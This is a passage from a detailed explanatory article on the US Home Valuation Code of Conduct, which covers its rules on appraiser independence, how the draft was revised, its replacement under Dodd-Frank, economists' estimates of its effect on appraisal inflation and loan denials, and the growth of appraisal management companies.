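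The Code also affected lenders that never dealt with either company. Large lenders often buy loans from smaller ones and resell them, and Freddie Mac told them in April 2009 that it would not accept such a loan if the original lender had broken the Code. In the same answers, reproduced in Working RE's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct Q&A* (2013), Freddie Mac said that the Code applied nationwide, not just in New York.

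The Code took effect in May 2009, 14 months after the agreement. Congress took much longer. Representative Paul Kanjorski was already working on a bill against pressure on appraisers in November 2007. Congress included similar language in a housing law in the summer of 2008, but that ban covered only certain federally insured mortgages. Congress did not pass a general ban until July 2010, and lenders did not have to follow the resulting federal rule until April 2011.

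The Federal Reserve used its existing powers to write appraiser independence requirements in 2008, and they took effect in October 2009, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Federal Reserve Board's Interim Final Rule on Valuation Independence*. Cuomo's Code had taken effect only five months before this ordinary regulation.

The companies had a bigger advantage in enforcement, because they didn't have to win a lawsuit before demanding that a lender buy back a loan. Paul Bossidy, who ran a firm that checked loans for investors, told American Banker that forced buybacks had improved appraisals. Lenders were paying full price for returned loans worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar.

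Suppose Fannie Mae makes the lender buy back the $270,000 loan from the earlier example when it is worth 35 cents on the dollar. Ignoring any principal the borrower has repaid, the lender pays $270,000 for an asset worth $94,500 and loses $175,500. If the lender normally earns $2,700 on a loan, that loss equals its profit on 65 loans. By comparison, New York's penalties against First American came to about $400 per appraisal.

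Bossidy was talking about bad appraisals in general, but a lender could break the Code without producing one. Freddie Mac said it would apply the same remedies to a breach of the Code as to any other broken warranty. It could also suspend or end a lender's right to sell it loans if the lender failed to correct the problem.

Both companies could have done much of this years earlier. When Fannie Mae announced the agreement, it said its guide "has always stated" that lenders must buy back loans that don't meet its standards (American Banker, *Fannie Mae Reaches Agreement with New York Attorney General*). It had that power throughout the years when 11,000 appraisers were signing their petition, but it agreed to the Code only after Cuomo's subpoena.

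### What the Code required

The final text, FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2008), begins by forbidding anyone acting for a lender to influence an appraisal through coercion, bribery "or in any other manner". It then gives examples, many of which match tactics that appraisers had complained about. A lender could not withhold payment for a report. It also could not ask for an estimate or a list of comparable sales before the appraiser had finished, which ruled out "dialing for values".

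The Code also forbade lenders to try to influence an appraisal by withholding future business, threatening to withhold it or promising more. This closed a gap in the old ban on contingent fees, which had covered only the current job, but the new rule was hard to enforce. A lender that removed an appraiser from its approved list or blacklisted him had to send him prompt written notice with evidence of a substantive reason, such as poor work. An appraiser who stayed on the list but got no more orders received no notice and had little basis for a complaint.

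The code barred lenders from giving the appraiser a target value or the proposed loan amount, but it still allowed them to share the sales contract. An appraiser valuing a house for a purchase would therefore still know the price before starting. This ban made more difference to refinancings, where the lender's estimate had been the only target.

A lender that disliked an appraisal could order another only if it had a reasonable basis, recorded in the loan file, for thinking the first was flawed, or if it was following a written review policy adopted in advance. If it ended up with two values, it had to have a policy of using the more reliable one, even if the other was higher.

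The code barred mortgage brokers and estate agents from any role in choosing the appraiser. Freddie Mac told lenders that a broker could not even pick a name from the lender's approved list, or choose between two appraisal management companies that the lender used. The broker could start an order through the lender's website, provided that the lender or its agent then selected the appraiser.

The Code put the same restriction on the lender's own loan production staff. Freddie Mac defined these as anyone responsible for generating loan volume or approving loans, and their subordinates. An employee on a fixed salary still could not order appraisals if she reported to the head of loan production. Loan production staff also had no say in which appraisers joined or left the approved list. Washington Mutual's loan staff chose its "proven" panel, which would have broken this rule even if nobody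 had mentioned a value to the appraisers.

Loan production staff could still contact an appraiser who could not find the house or get inside, but they could not discuss anything that affected the valuation. Other employees could ask the appraiser to explain his reasoning or correct "objective factual errors". For example, they could ask him to correct a wrong floor area, but if they disagreed about which nearby sale made the best comparison, they could only ask him to explain his choice.

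To check that these rules were working, each lender had to retest a random 10% of the valuations it used, or another statistically valid sample. With a 10% sample, an appraiser who inflated five reports for one lender would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of having at least one retested. The chance of punishment would be lower, because the reviewer would also have to conclude that the value was outside the honest range. The lender ran the tests itself and had a reason not to look too hard, because it had to report bad results to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which could then make it buy the loan back.

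If a lender had reasonable grounds to believe that an appraiser or management company was breaking the law or acting unethically, the lender had to tell the state licensing agency. These agencies averaged three staff members, so a referral did not guarantee an investigation.

Borrowers gained the right to a copy of the appraisal at least three days before closing, though they could waive the deadline. The lender could charge for the appraisal but not for the copy. A buyer could now see whether the house had been appraised below the agreed price, but had little time to act if the copy arrived only three days before closing.

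The Code did not require lenders to get an appraisal. If Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac accepted a computer estimate of the home's value for a particular loan, the lender could use that instead.

### How the draft changed

The original *Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, attached to the March 2008 agreement, was stricter than the revised version about how a lender could organise its appraisals. FHFA (2008), the agency that had replaced OFHEO, announced the revised version on 23 December after a comment period and moved the start date from January to May 2009.

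| Subject | Draft, March 2008 | Final version, December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisers on the lender's staff | Could not value homes for new loans | Could do so if independent of sales and loan production |
| Management companies owned by the lender | Acceptable only if the lender held 20% or less and had no role in daily operations or choosing appraisers | Acceptable at any level of ownership, with safeguards |
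| Contact between loan production staff and appraisers | None | None that affected the valuation |
| Complaints | Each lender runs a hotline and starts an inquiry within 72 hours | A new independent institute runs the hotline |
| Retesting of appraisals | Lender reports the results to the institute and regulators | Lender reports bad results to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
| Blacklists | No specific rule | Lender must notify the appraiser and give evidence |

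Bank regulators had objected to the draft most strongly. John Dugan, the comptroller of the currency, who supervised national banks, sent Lockhart a 12-page letter calling the agreement illegal and asking him to withdraw it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal on outside mortgage appraisals protested*. Dugan's office argued that the Code was in effect a federal rule made without the procedure federal law requires, that OFHEO had exceeded its authority, and that the Code unlawfully restricted national banks' lending, according to National Mortgage Professional's *NAMB meets with staff from Attorney General Coumo's office* (2008). It also argued that Congress should set appraisal standards.

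The dispute was over whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were acting as customers or as regulators. A company can usually decide what it buys, and these two had always set conditions for loans. But a state prosecutor and a federal agency had written the new conditions, and few lenders were in a position to refuse them. Dugan had earlier told National Mortgage News that he was uncomfortable with a "one-off agreement with a single state" having a national effect. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators then joined his office in asking OFHEO to exempt federally regulated lenders, the publication reported.

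The regulators also thought the draft addressed the wrong problem. The Office of Thrift Supervision (2008) argued that ownership alone does not determine whether an appraisal is independent, and that making lenders outsource appraisals would not ensure independence. The Washington Mutual case supports this argument, since eAppraiseIT belonged to a different company and, according to Cuomo's complaint, still gave in to the lender's pressure. The agency's claim that existing rules were sufficient is less convincing, because it supervised Washington Mutual, whose loan staff allegedly demanded the "proven" panel while those rules were in force.

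The same letter warned that some lenders would also have to end contracts, replace technology or sell subsidiaries. It objected that the Code did not explain when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would return a loan, so an appraiser's claim of coercion might expose a lender to enormous losses. This uncertainty probably made lenders more careful. People in the appraisal industry later told GAO that some lenders turned to management companies because they thought doing so would make compliance easy to show.

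Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, supported the ban on coercion in their letter as the most direct way to protect appraisers (FTC, 2008). They were more worried that the rules on who could order an appraisal or own the firm that provided it might raise prices without enough benefit to consumers.

Their main example was the mortgage broker. A broker could order one appraisal and show it to several lenders to find the best loan. If three lenders each required their own, a borrower might pay $1,050 for three $350 appraisals to make the same comparison. Brokers also defended their relationships with appraisers. In an article quoted by first tuesday Journal, one person in the industry said that appraisers gave brokers great service because brokers sent them a lot of business and paid promptly. That may well be true, but appraisers' reliance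 on this business also gave brokers power over them.

Lenders and their regulators won the most important changes. A lender could keep its own appraisers, or use a management company it owned, if it met eight conditions. For example, sales staff could not know which appraiser had an assignment until the appraiser finished it, and the appraiser's pay could not depend on the appraised value or on the loan closing. An outside auditor had to check the lender's appraisal department every year, unless a government regulator already examined it. The final Code exempted some small banks from these conditions.

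Brokers got much less. They still could not order appraisals themselves, but a lender could now accept an appraisal that another lender had ordered, even if a broker had handled the application. This reduced the risk of paying for a second appraisal.

Independent appraisers told HousingWire that the revised Code would effectively force them to work for appraisal management companies, although it did not require lenders to use one. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission later pointed out that some lenders owned all or part of the management companies they used, and asked for a ban on the practice.

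### The monitoring institute

The 2008 agreements also provided for a watchdog, the Independent Valuation Protection Institute. Appraisers would be able to report pressure to it in confidence, and borrowers would be able to call its hotline. It could mediate complaints or pass them to regulators and prosecutors, and it would report publicly on its work. Cuomo's office and OFHEO both had to approve its directors, who could have no financial connection to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the lenders that sold loans to either company.

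Each company agreed to pay $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $3 million in each of the next three. That made $12 million each, or $24 million in total. Most of the agreement would expire after 28 months, but the provisions on the institute would not, so the institute could have outlasted the Code.

The institute did not exist when the Code took effect in May 2009. In June, FHFA's general counsel, Alfred Pollard, told the Center for Public Integrity that an appraiser under pressure should "go up in the institution" and speak to the boss of whoever was applying the pressure. Pamela Crowley, who ran a website on mortgage fraud, asked what that would achieve "other than get the appraiser blacklisted".

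The changes to the draft had made this problem worse. The final Code no longer required each lender to run a hotline, because the institute was supposed to take complaints instead. It also banned retaliation only against people who complained to the institute. Freddie Mac told lenders that the provisions on the institute would not apply until it existed. The ban therefore did not protect an appraiser who reported pressure to a lender in 2009.

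In April 2010, FHFA told the National Association of Realtors that it was still working on the institute (FHFA, 2010), but it cancelled the plan a month later. FHFA had been running Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as conservator since September 2008, when the government took control of them to keep them from failing. FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, wrote to Cuomo that he could not justify the expense after the companies had drawn billions of dollars from taxpayers. His letter appears with FHFA's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac to Deploy Appraisal Complaint Process* (2010).

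DeMarco told the companies to set up an online complaint form instead. They would act on the complaints, refer cases to state regulators and send summaries to FHFA and Cuomo's office. This was cheaper, and DeMarco called it more practical, but it meant that the companies that bought the loans would also handle the complaints. The Appraisal Institute, a professional association unconnected to the planned watchdog, told Inman (2010) it was disappointed and hoped the companies would "do more than simply make referrals".

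The saving was small compared with the billions DeMarco cited, and the form arrived only months before the Code ended. For most of the time the Code was in force, there was no independent body to receive complaints. The Code relied on lenders to police themselves and on the companies' threat to return loans.

### What replaced the Code

The Code was always temporary. FHFA expected it to run until 1 November 2010 because it had started late. A House committee had already voted to end it once a new federal agency set its own standards, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *HVCC Sunset Provision Added to Consumer Protection Legislation* (2009).

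The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, replaced the Code slightly early. The Act gave regulators 90 days to write a new rule and ended the Code once they issued it. The Federal Reserve issued the rule in October, HousingWire reported.

The Act put appraisal independence into the Truth in Lending Act, the main federal law on consumer credit (United States Code, *Appraisal independence requirements*, 2015). The Code of Conduct had banned coercion only for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Act extended the ban to any consumer loan secured by the borrower's main home, including loans that the lender keeps (Federal Register, 2010).

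The Act also bars appraisers and management companies from having a financial interest in the property or the loan. A lender that learns of coercion or a conflict of interest before closing may not go ahead with the loan, and the parties involved must report misconduct to state licensing authorities, according to the Federal Reserve's summary on GovInfo. The Act sets rules for appraisers' fees and for registering management companies.

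After the statute passed, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could still set appraisal rules for the loans they bought. In October 2010, they replaced the Code with their own Appraiser Independence Requirements, which Fannie Mae had expected to be "substantially similar", according to HousingWire. That December, bank regulators revised their guidelines for the lenders they supervise. A bank selling a loan to Fannie Mae therefore had to satisfy the federal statute, its regulator's guidelines and Fannie Mae's requirements.

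GAO found in 2011 that these policies shared the Code's main restrictions on selecting, contacting and coercing appraisers.

These rules remain the basis of appraisal independence in 2026. The statute, as posted on congress.wiki in April, still includes the fee rules and the clause ending the Code. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still apply their Appraiser Independence Requirements, which Freddie Mac says have helped improve the appraisal process.

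## What the Code did to appraised values and to lending

Low appraisals became much more common around the time the Code took effect. According to Ding and Nakamura, they made up 4% to 6% of purchase appraisals in 2006 and 2007, 8.3% in the last quarter of 2008 and 15.2% in the third quarter of 2009. But the housing market had also collapsed, so appraisers would probably have reported more low values in 2009 under any rules.

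### Separating the Code from the crash

Three groups of economists tried to isolate the Code's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They looked for loans that the Code did not cover, or affected less, and used them to estimate what would have happened without it:

effect = (change in covered loans) − (change in comparison loans)

Suppose the share of low appraisals rises from 10% to 15% among covered loans and from 10% to 13% among other loans. The method attributes 3 percentage points of the rise among covered loans to the market and the remaining 2 to the Code.

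This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the Code, which was a strong assumption in 2009. Small starter homes had lost more value than expensive ones. Comparable sales included foreclosed homes, and appraisers had fewer ordinary sales to use. If any of this affected covered loans more than other loans, the method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the Code.

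The Code could also affect loans it did not formally cover. A lender that set up a separate department to order appraisals might well use it for every loan. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, adopted the Code in January 2010. If the comparison loans changed for reasons like these, the method would miss part of the effect.

### Home purchases

Ding and Nakamura used loan size to separate loans the Code covered from loans it didn't. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot buy loans above a legal limit, then $417,000 in most of the country, so the Code did not apply to larger "jumbo" loans. They mainly compared October 2008 through March 2009 with June through November 2009, leaving out April and May, when lenders were adjusting.

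The appraisals came from a database built by the company FNC from major lenders' records. It included appraisals for loans that were never made, which most earlier research had missed. Federal records of mortgage applications supplied the denials. These are the raw results, before any adjustment for other differences between the groups:

| Outcome | Covered, before | Covered, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after | Difference in changes |
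|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal below the contract price | 10.99% | 15.19% | 11.43% | 14.16% | +1.47 points |
| Appraisal equal to the contract price | 34.69% | 36.13% | 38.04% | 39.94% | −0.46 points |
| Appraisal more than 5% above it | 13.63% | 9.31% | 15.65% | 11.91% | −0.58 points |
| Application denied for insufficient collateral | 3.19% | 2.68% | 5.57% | 4.09% | +0.97 points |
| Application denied for any reason | 16.07% | 11.21% | 23.94% | 16.73% | +2.35 points |

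After adjusting for the lender, the city, recent price changes and local foreclosures, Ding and Nakamura estimated that the Code raised the share of low appraisals by 2.1 percentage points. They also estimated that it cut the share of appraisals more than 5% above the contract price by 1.2 points, although that result was only weakly significant. The effect on low appraisals was 3.0 points over the first three months and 1.9 points over a year. So the Code accounts for between a third and a half of the increase in low appraisals among covered purchases, and the market accounts for most of the rest.

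The Code could have applied to most of the comparison group, which was meant to contain exempt purchases. FNC's records gave a rounded price but no loan amount, so the economists treated a purchase as exempt if the price was more than 1.25 times the loan limit, or $521,250 in most places. A buyer putting 20% down on such a house would need a jumbo loan. But many buyers of expensive homes put down more, and only about 23% of these purchases used jumbo loans.

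Ding and Nakamura argue that this makes 2.1 points an underestimate. Their estimate rose to 3.3 points when they compared covered purchases with even more expensive homes, where jumbo loans were more common. But the true effect is unlikely to be many times larger. If the Code had affected covered purchases in the comparison group as much as any others, the effect would be about 9 points (2.1 ÷ 0.23). The share of covered purchases with low appraisals rose by only 4.2 points in total, so a 9-point effect would mean that the share would have fallen without the Code, which is unlikely during a housing crash.

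More likely, those purchases had little appraisal inflation for the Code to correct. Ding and Nakamura give the example of a $400,000 home bought with a $300,000 loan, or 75% of the price. Even if the home were appraised at $375,000, the loan would be only 80% of the appraised value, so the appraiser has little reason to inflate the appraisal.

The estimated effect also varied by state. It was 4.7 points in California, Arizona, Florida and Nevada, where the crash was worst, but under 1 point and only weakly significant in the other states. The Code may have mattered more where values were most uncertain. Alternatively, the comparison may not work in those four states because cheaper and more expensive homes fared too differently there.

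Denials for insufficient collateral fell both among applications covered by the Code and in the comparison group, but they fell less among covered applications. Ding and Nakamura estimate that the Code left the denial rate for covered applications 1.2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a large effect relative to starting rates of 3.2% for covered applications and 5.6% for the comparison group.

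The 3.3-point estimate for denials of all kinds is weaker evidence, because covered applications started with a much lower denial rate, which had less room to fall. Relative to where it started, the rate fell by 30% in both groups. Denials for insufficient collateral fell less among covered applications by the same measure, 16% against 27% in the comparison group. Over a full year, however, the estimated effect on collateral denials was only 0.5 points.

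Even a 1.2-point rise in denials looks high next to the 2.1-point rise in low appraisals, because more than half of the extra low appraisals would have had to end in a denial. In Fannie Mae's later data, a low appraisal raised the chance of a delayed or cancelled sale by only seven points. Buyers in 2009 may have been less able to find the extra cash to make up for a low appraisal, but the housing market, rather than the Code, probably caused some of the estimated rise in denials.

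### Refinancings

The Code had more scope to change refinancings because it banned target values. Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, measured the bias much as earlier researchers had, but worked forward from the owner's original purchase price instead of back from a later sale.

Shi and Zhang compared refinance loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought with other refinance loans. Appraisal bias fell more on the loans the two companies bought. Those made after May 2009 also defaulted less often than the others, as one would expect if the houses were worth what the appraisers said. But if the two companies tightened other lending standards at the same time, that would also have reduced defaults.

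*Can regulation de-bias appraisers?* (Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao, 2020) compared refinancings at large lenders with those at small lenders and with a placebo sample, in which the Code should have had no effect. The Code reduced inflated valuations at the large lenders by 16%, so if 30 in every 100 had been inflated before, about 25 would be afterwards.

The reduction was concentrated in markets with few sales and little financial distress. Where few homes sell, the evidence supports a wider range of values, so an appraiser has more room to please a client. That may explain why removing the pressure mattered more in those markets. It is less clear why the effect on refinancings was strongest in places with little distress, since the effect on purchases was strongest in the hardest-hit states.

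The two refinancing studies disagree about defaults. Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao found that the Code increased defaults and made borrowers less likely to repay early, while Shi and Zhang found fewer defaults on covered loans. The studies used different comparison groups, and large lenders may have differed from small ones in ways that loans bought by Fannie Mae did not differ from other loans. Some owners may also have fallen behind on their existing loans because they could no longer get the inflated appraisals they needed to refinance again. Until someone reconciles the two results, the evidence that the Code made mortgages safer is weaker than the evidence that it reduced appraisal inflation.

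Liu and McManus (2020), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Home Appraisals Using Refinance Transactions*, studied how precise appraisals were rather than whether they were too high. They compared how well appraisals and a computer model's valuations predicted which borrowers would default, and used the results to estimate the appraisers' typical error. It fell from about 19% before the Code to about 12% afterwards. This is a big improvement, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, and the period before the Code included the boom and most of the crash.

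### What the extra low appraisals meant

The Code could have led to more low appraisals in three ways. Appraisers who would once have raised their estimates to match the contract price may have felt free to report their honest estimates. They may also have feared blame for the next bad loan, or they may have been valuing houses in neighbourhoods they didn't know.

The number of low appraisals doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it rises whenever recent sales become a poor guide to current prices. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Appraisal time adjustments are underused*, low appraisals reached 15% again in 2021, when appraisers were lagging behind a fast-rising market. By then, the independence rules had been in place for more than a decade.

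Lack of local knowledge is unlikely to be the main explanation for the Code's effect. Appraisers working in unfamiliar areas should make more mistakes in both directions, but appraisals far above the contract price became rarer. Critics mostly blamed appraisal management companies for sending appraisers to places they didn't know. In FNC's data, these companies' share of appraisals rose from about 4.5% in the second quarter of 2009 to almost half by the end of 2011, yet the Code's estimated effect was largest in its first three months.

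The management companies may have grown faster than FNC's data suggest. In a survey by the National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body, the share of appraisers who got more than half their work from these companies had already risen from 14% to 39%. Builder's *7 Ways the New Appraisal Code Goes Wrong* reports that 16% of appraisers in the survey did more than a tenth of their work in less familiar areas. That would lead to some bad appraisals, but most appraisers still worked mainly in places they knew.

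Excessive caution is harder to rule out. Ding and Nakamura concluded that lenders and appraisers had generally become more conservative, and the effect faded as people got used to the new system. Some of the caution may have come from lenders alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Fannie Mae to prohibit lenders from changing home appraisals* (2010) reported that lenders might be lowering the figures appraisers submitted, so a low value in a lender's records may not always have been the appraiser's opinion.

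Researchers need a second estimate of a house's value to judge whether a low appraisal was honest. Fannie Mae compared 285,494 purchase appraisals from 2011 and 2012 with values from its own computer model. The odds of a low appraisal were about six times higher when the model's value was also below the contract price. Many low appraisals were probably correct warnings that the buyer was paying too much, although a model that relies on the same nearby sales as an appraiser can produce the same error.

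Even when the model's estimate supported the price, low appraisals were more common where prices were rising, where few homes had sold nearby, and where the appraiser had used foreclosures as comparable sales. Some buyers and sellers therefore had good reason to complain. The additional low appraisals under the Code most likely came mainly from honest estimates and caution, and less from unfamiliarity.

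### Complaints about lost sales, delay and cost

Builders said the Code was destroying sales. More than a quarter of those surveyed by their trade association in 2009 had lost signed contracts, and nearly 60% blamed "inadequate appraisals", Builder magazine reports. 54% said some appraisals had come in below the cost of building the house. Those appraisals may still have been right, because in a crash a new house can be worth less than it cost to build.

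Estate agents also complained about delays. In Shindle (2009), *Survey shows HVCC affecting housing*, 76% of agents said appraisals were taking longer, and nearly 37% said they had lost sales because of a delayed appraisal. Builder reports what appear to be the same answers (20% of agents lost more than one sale and 17% lost one) but presents them as evidence about low appraisals. The agents' association backed a bill to suspend the Code for 18 months. One of its sponsors was Paul Kanjorski, who had earlier worked on a ban on pressuring appraisers. The bill had 37 supporters in Congress when Shindle wrote, but the Code stayed in force.

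These surveys make the problem look more common than it was because they count people rather than sales. In a similar 2012 survey, 33% of agents reported problems with low appraisals in the previous three months. Fannie Mae found at about that time that 8.2% of appraisals were low. At that rate, an agent with five contracts in three months would have a 35% chance of encountering at least one low appraisal (1 − 0.918⁵), so the two figures could both be right.

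Fannie Mae also estimated that low appraisals reduced home purchases in the 20 largest metropolitan areas by about 0.3% on average, and by 1.3% in the worst-affected area. They lowered prices by about 0.2%. These figures cover all low appraisals, including those that would have happened without the Code. More sales may have been lost in 2009, when low appraisals were more common, but the losses would have had to be many times larger to hold back the whole housing market.

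The builders' complaint about foreclosures has some support. For each additional percentage point of distressed sales among the comparables, the odds of a low appraisal rose by about 1%. But the crash caused the foreclosures. Builders also warned of a spiral in which a low appraisal would force down the price of one house, and that price would then lower the appraisal of the next. Ding and Nakamura thought the Code might have worsened the fall in prices, but in their data prices were lowest in the first quarter of 2009, before the Code took effect.

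There is less evidence about delay and cost. The three studies examined valuations, lending decisions and loan performance, but did not measure how long appraisals took or track fees. Brokers had warned that borrowers would pay for repeated appraisals, and 70% of the appraisers in the survey that Builder describes said consumers were paying more. Both complaints are plausible, since lenders had only a few months to reorganise how they ordered appraisals. But the surveys came from groups that wanted the Code changed, and they asked respondents for their impressions rather than for invoices.

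### Why valuations stayed inflated

The Code reduced appraisal inflation, but Ding and Nakamura found that valuations "remained inflated on average". For home purchases, the share of appraisals that matched the contract price was about 30% in 1993 and about the same in the 2013 to 2015 data that Calem and colleagues used.

The main reason is that the Code did not change the lending rule, so an appraisal still affected a purchase loan only if it fell below the contract price. The Code restricted what the people in the deal could do to the appraiser, but the appraiser still knew what value they wanted.

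Calem and colleagues found signs of this incentive. Appraisals were most likely to come in at or above the contract price when the buyer was borrowing exactly 80%, 90% or another percentage of the price at which mortgage insurance gets more expensive. An honest appraiser would have no reason to value a house more highly because its buyer was short of cash.

One argument is that the rule limiting how lenders can respond to a low appraisal gives appraisers an incentive to inflate values. If a lender could treat a low appraisal as information about risk, it could still approve the loan or ask for a slightly higher interest rate. An appraiser would then have less reason to inflate the value, because an honest figure would no longer threaten the deal.

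The rule also makes the lender's valuation too low when everyone is honest. Suppose contract prices and appraisals both vary randomly around a house's true value. The lower of the two will then fall below that value by an average of about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gap between them. If that standard deviation is 5%, the lender will undervalue a $300,000 house by an average of about 2%, or $6,000. Some of the upward bias in appraisals therefore offsets the rule's downward bias. However, Calem and colleagues found that appraisals predicted defaults somewhat less well than a computer model did, so lenders were losing useful information.

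They do not recommend abolishing the rule, and note that it may solve problems outside their model.

Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, studied 9 million refinance appraisals from 2013 to 2017. Each loan application included the value that the owner and loan officer hoped for, but nobody was allowed to tell the appraiser what it was. About 7% of appraisals matched that value exactly. In purchases, where the appraiser sees the contract, the share that matched the contract price exactly was about four times as high.

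Part of that gap is legitimate, because a price a buyer has agreed to pay is good evidence of what a house is worth and an owner's hope is not. But Krivorotov and Lacour-Little could not explain even the 7% by coincidence or rounding. The matches were concentrated among certain appraisers, so someone, perhaps the owner, was probably still telling those appraisers the number.

It is less certain that appraisers still gained by pleasing lenders. *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior* (Agarwal, Song and Yao, 2017) found that appraisers benefited when their valuations helped sales go through and suffered when their valuations disrupted them. But refinance appraisers who often matched the hoped-for value did not get more work than others. Some appraisers may still value high out of habit or to avoid defending an unwelcome figure, even when no lender rewards them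 for it.

### Which parts of the Code mattered

The Code's rules took effect together, so a comparison of covered and uncovered loans measures only their combined effect. Economists could isolate each rule's effect only if some lenders had adopted one rule without the others.

The monitoring institute never opened, so it can't have caused any of the improvement. Appraisal management companies probably didn't cause most of the early rise in low appraisals, if FNC's figures on their growth are right. The low rate of exact matches on refinancings suggests that keeping the desired value from an appraiser helps, but nobody has comparable figures from before the Code to show how much that rate changed.

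The effect of barring brokers from choosing appraisers is harder to judge. Refinance appraisals had been more inflated on loans that came through brokers, so the ban should have helped, but the studies' main estimates combine its effect with that of the new limits on lenders' own staff. The studies also can't show whether retesting 10% of appraisals deterred anyone, because they would count a lender as covered by the Code even if it merely filled in the forms instead of checking the appraisals carefully.

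## Appraisal management companies and their critics

Within two years of the Code, lenders were sending most of their appraisal orders to management companies, which chose the appraisers for them. A study by FHFA staff, *Are Appraisal Management Companies Value-Adding?* (Shui and Murthy, 2018), traces the business to the late 1960s. The first such company is generally thought to be Lenders Service Inc., according to an obituary of its co-founder, *Bob Murphy, appraisal management company pioneer, dies* (Finkelstein, 2026).

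### An order from request to payment

A lender that uses a management company sends its request there instead of to an appraiser. In January 2021, for example, Rocket Mortgage contracted with Solidifi for an appraisal on a refinancing in Denver, according to a housing discrimination complaint by the Justice Department (2024). Solidifi keeps a panel of appraisers who can take such orders. The Texas Legislature defines a panel as a pool of licensed or certified appraisers who work for the company as independent contractors.

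The company then picks someone from its panel. Executives told GAO that they use software to find the best-qualified appraiser, based on the type of assignment, the distance to the house, and each appraiser's record for punctuality and quality. Appraisers can state their own fees, and some companies show them the range that others on the panel charge. The executives said they compared fees only when two appraisers were equally qualified, and might then choose the cheaper one.

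The appraiser accepts a fee and a deadline, then inspects the house and writes the report much as he would for a lender. The company tracks the order and follows up with him if he is late.

When the report arrives, software checks it for gaps and contradictions and may compare the value with a computer model's estimate. Staff reviewers, often former appraisers or underwriters, look at any report the software flags. The company sends the finished report to the lender, and any questions from the lender or broker go back through the company. Brokers complained to GAO that this made even simple corrections slow.

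The borrower's appraisal fee covers both the appraiser and the appraisal management company. In an example one executive gave GAO, the appraiser receives about $250 of a $375 fee. The company keeps the other $125, of which $100 covers its costs and $25 is profit before tax.

### Why lenders switched

People in the industry told GAO in 2011 that lenders ordered an estimated 60% to 80% of appraisals through management companies, up from less than half before the Code. Nobody had figures for the whole industry, and FNC's data showed a lower share. But the higher range is plausible for later years. Of the 6.2 million purchase appraisals from late 2012 to early 2016 that Shui and Murthy started with, 62% came through management companies, 23% did not, and the records for the rest were unclear.

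The Code let lenders keep choosing appraisers themselves, provided that loan production staff had no part in it. A large bank might have to set up a separate department to do this, and a smaller lender might have few employees who didn't report to the head of loan production. Either could get this separation by hiring an appraisal management company. Several people GAO interviewed said some lenders thought the Code required them to use one.

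Some lenders had switched to management companies years earlier for reasons unrelated to independence. During the lending boom of the mid-2000s, lenders that expanded into new states needed appraisers in places where they knew none. A management company could find those appraisers, check their licences and follow up on late reports.

The switch could also save lenders money. Management companies charged lenders about as much as an independent appraiser would have, and lenders generally passed the whole charge on to the borrower. Suppose a lender orders 10,000 appraisals a year at $375 each and spends $100 per order on managing them. If it hires a management company for the same $375, it saves $1 million a year and its borrowers pay no more. The money comes out of the appraisers' fees. A lender that managed its own orders could try to recover the $1 million through a higher application fee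 or interest rate, but borrowers might notice and go elsewhere.

### The critics' case and the companies' reply

Appraisers' first complaint was about pay. Industry participants told GAO that management companies kept at least 30% of the fee, and some appraisers said they now did the same work for less. An appraiser with expenses of $150 per order would clear $225 on a $375 fee but only $100 on a $250 fee. He would need more than twice as many orders to earn the same income, which would leave him less time for each one. (The expenses are illustrative.)

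Critics also said that some companies chose the cheapest and fastest appraisers over those who knew the neighbourhood. The companies' incentives make this plausible. In GAO's example, the company makes $25 on an order, so finding an appraiser who will work for $225 instead of $250 doubles its profit. Losing a client over poor work would cost the company far more, but that happens only if the lender notices the poor work and objects to it. A lender that wants its loans to close may notice a late appraisal sooner than an inflated one.

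Appraiser groups also criticized the reviews, telling GAO that some reviewers cared more about how close an appraisal was to the computer model's value than about whether the comparable sales were suitable. In some cases, companies had told appraisers which sales to use after the appraisers' values differed from the model's. That would give appraisers the model's value as a target in place of the loan officer's. A commission doesn't influence the model's value, but an appraiser who adjusts his figure to match it is no longer giving an independent opinion.

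The companies replied that they vetted appraisers for education and experience, and that their reviews caught mistakes. One said its reviewers coached less experienced appraisers. The companies also did administrative work that someone would have to do anyway. The accounts of Real Matters, Solidifi's parent company, support the claim that this work is expensive. Real Matters (2026) reported revenues of $145.2 million in the nine months to June 2026, and transaction costs of $105.1 million, mostly payments to appraisers and others who carry out the orders. Operating expenses took another $39.2 million, leaving about $1 million before amortisation and other items. These figures also include its title business and its work in Canada.

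Its US appraisal business kept 26.3% of revenue after transaction costs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to MarketBeat (2025). That is slightly less than the 30% that GAO heard about and far less than some critics allege. A company can keep most of a fee without making much profit, because it also has to pay for software and reviewers. But those expenses don't make an appraiser who gets $250 of a $375 fee any better off.

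Some appraisers left the trade or switched to valuing commercial property, and small appraisal firms closed. The management companies' share of the blame is harder to determine. In 2011, some lenders and management companies told GAO that a surplus of appraisers in places where lending had slowed was pushing fees down. Shui and Murthy describe later complaints that a shortage of appraisers was causing delays and rush fees. Low pay could have caused the shortage by driving appraisers out, but lending had also recovered in the meantime.

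### Appraisals with and without a management company

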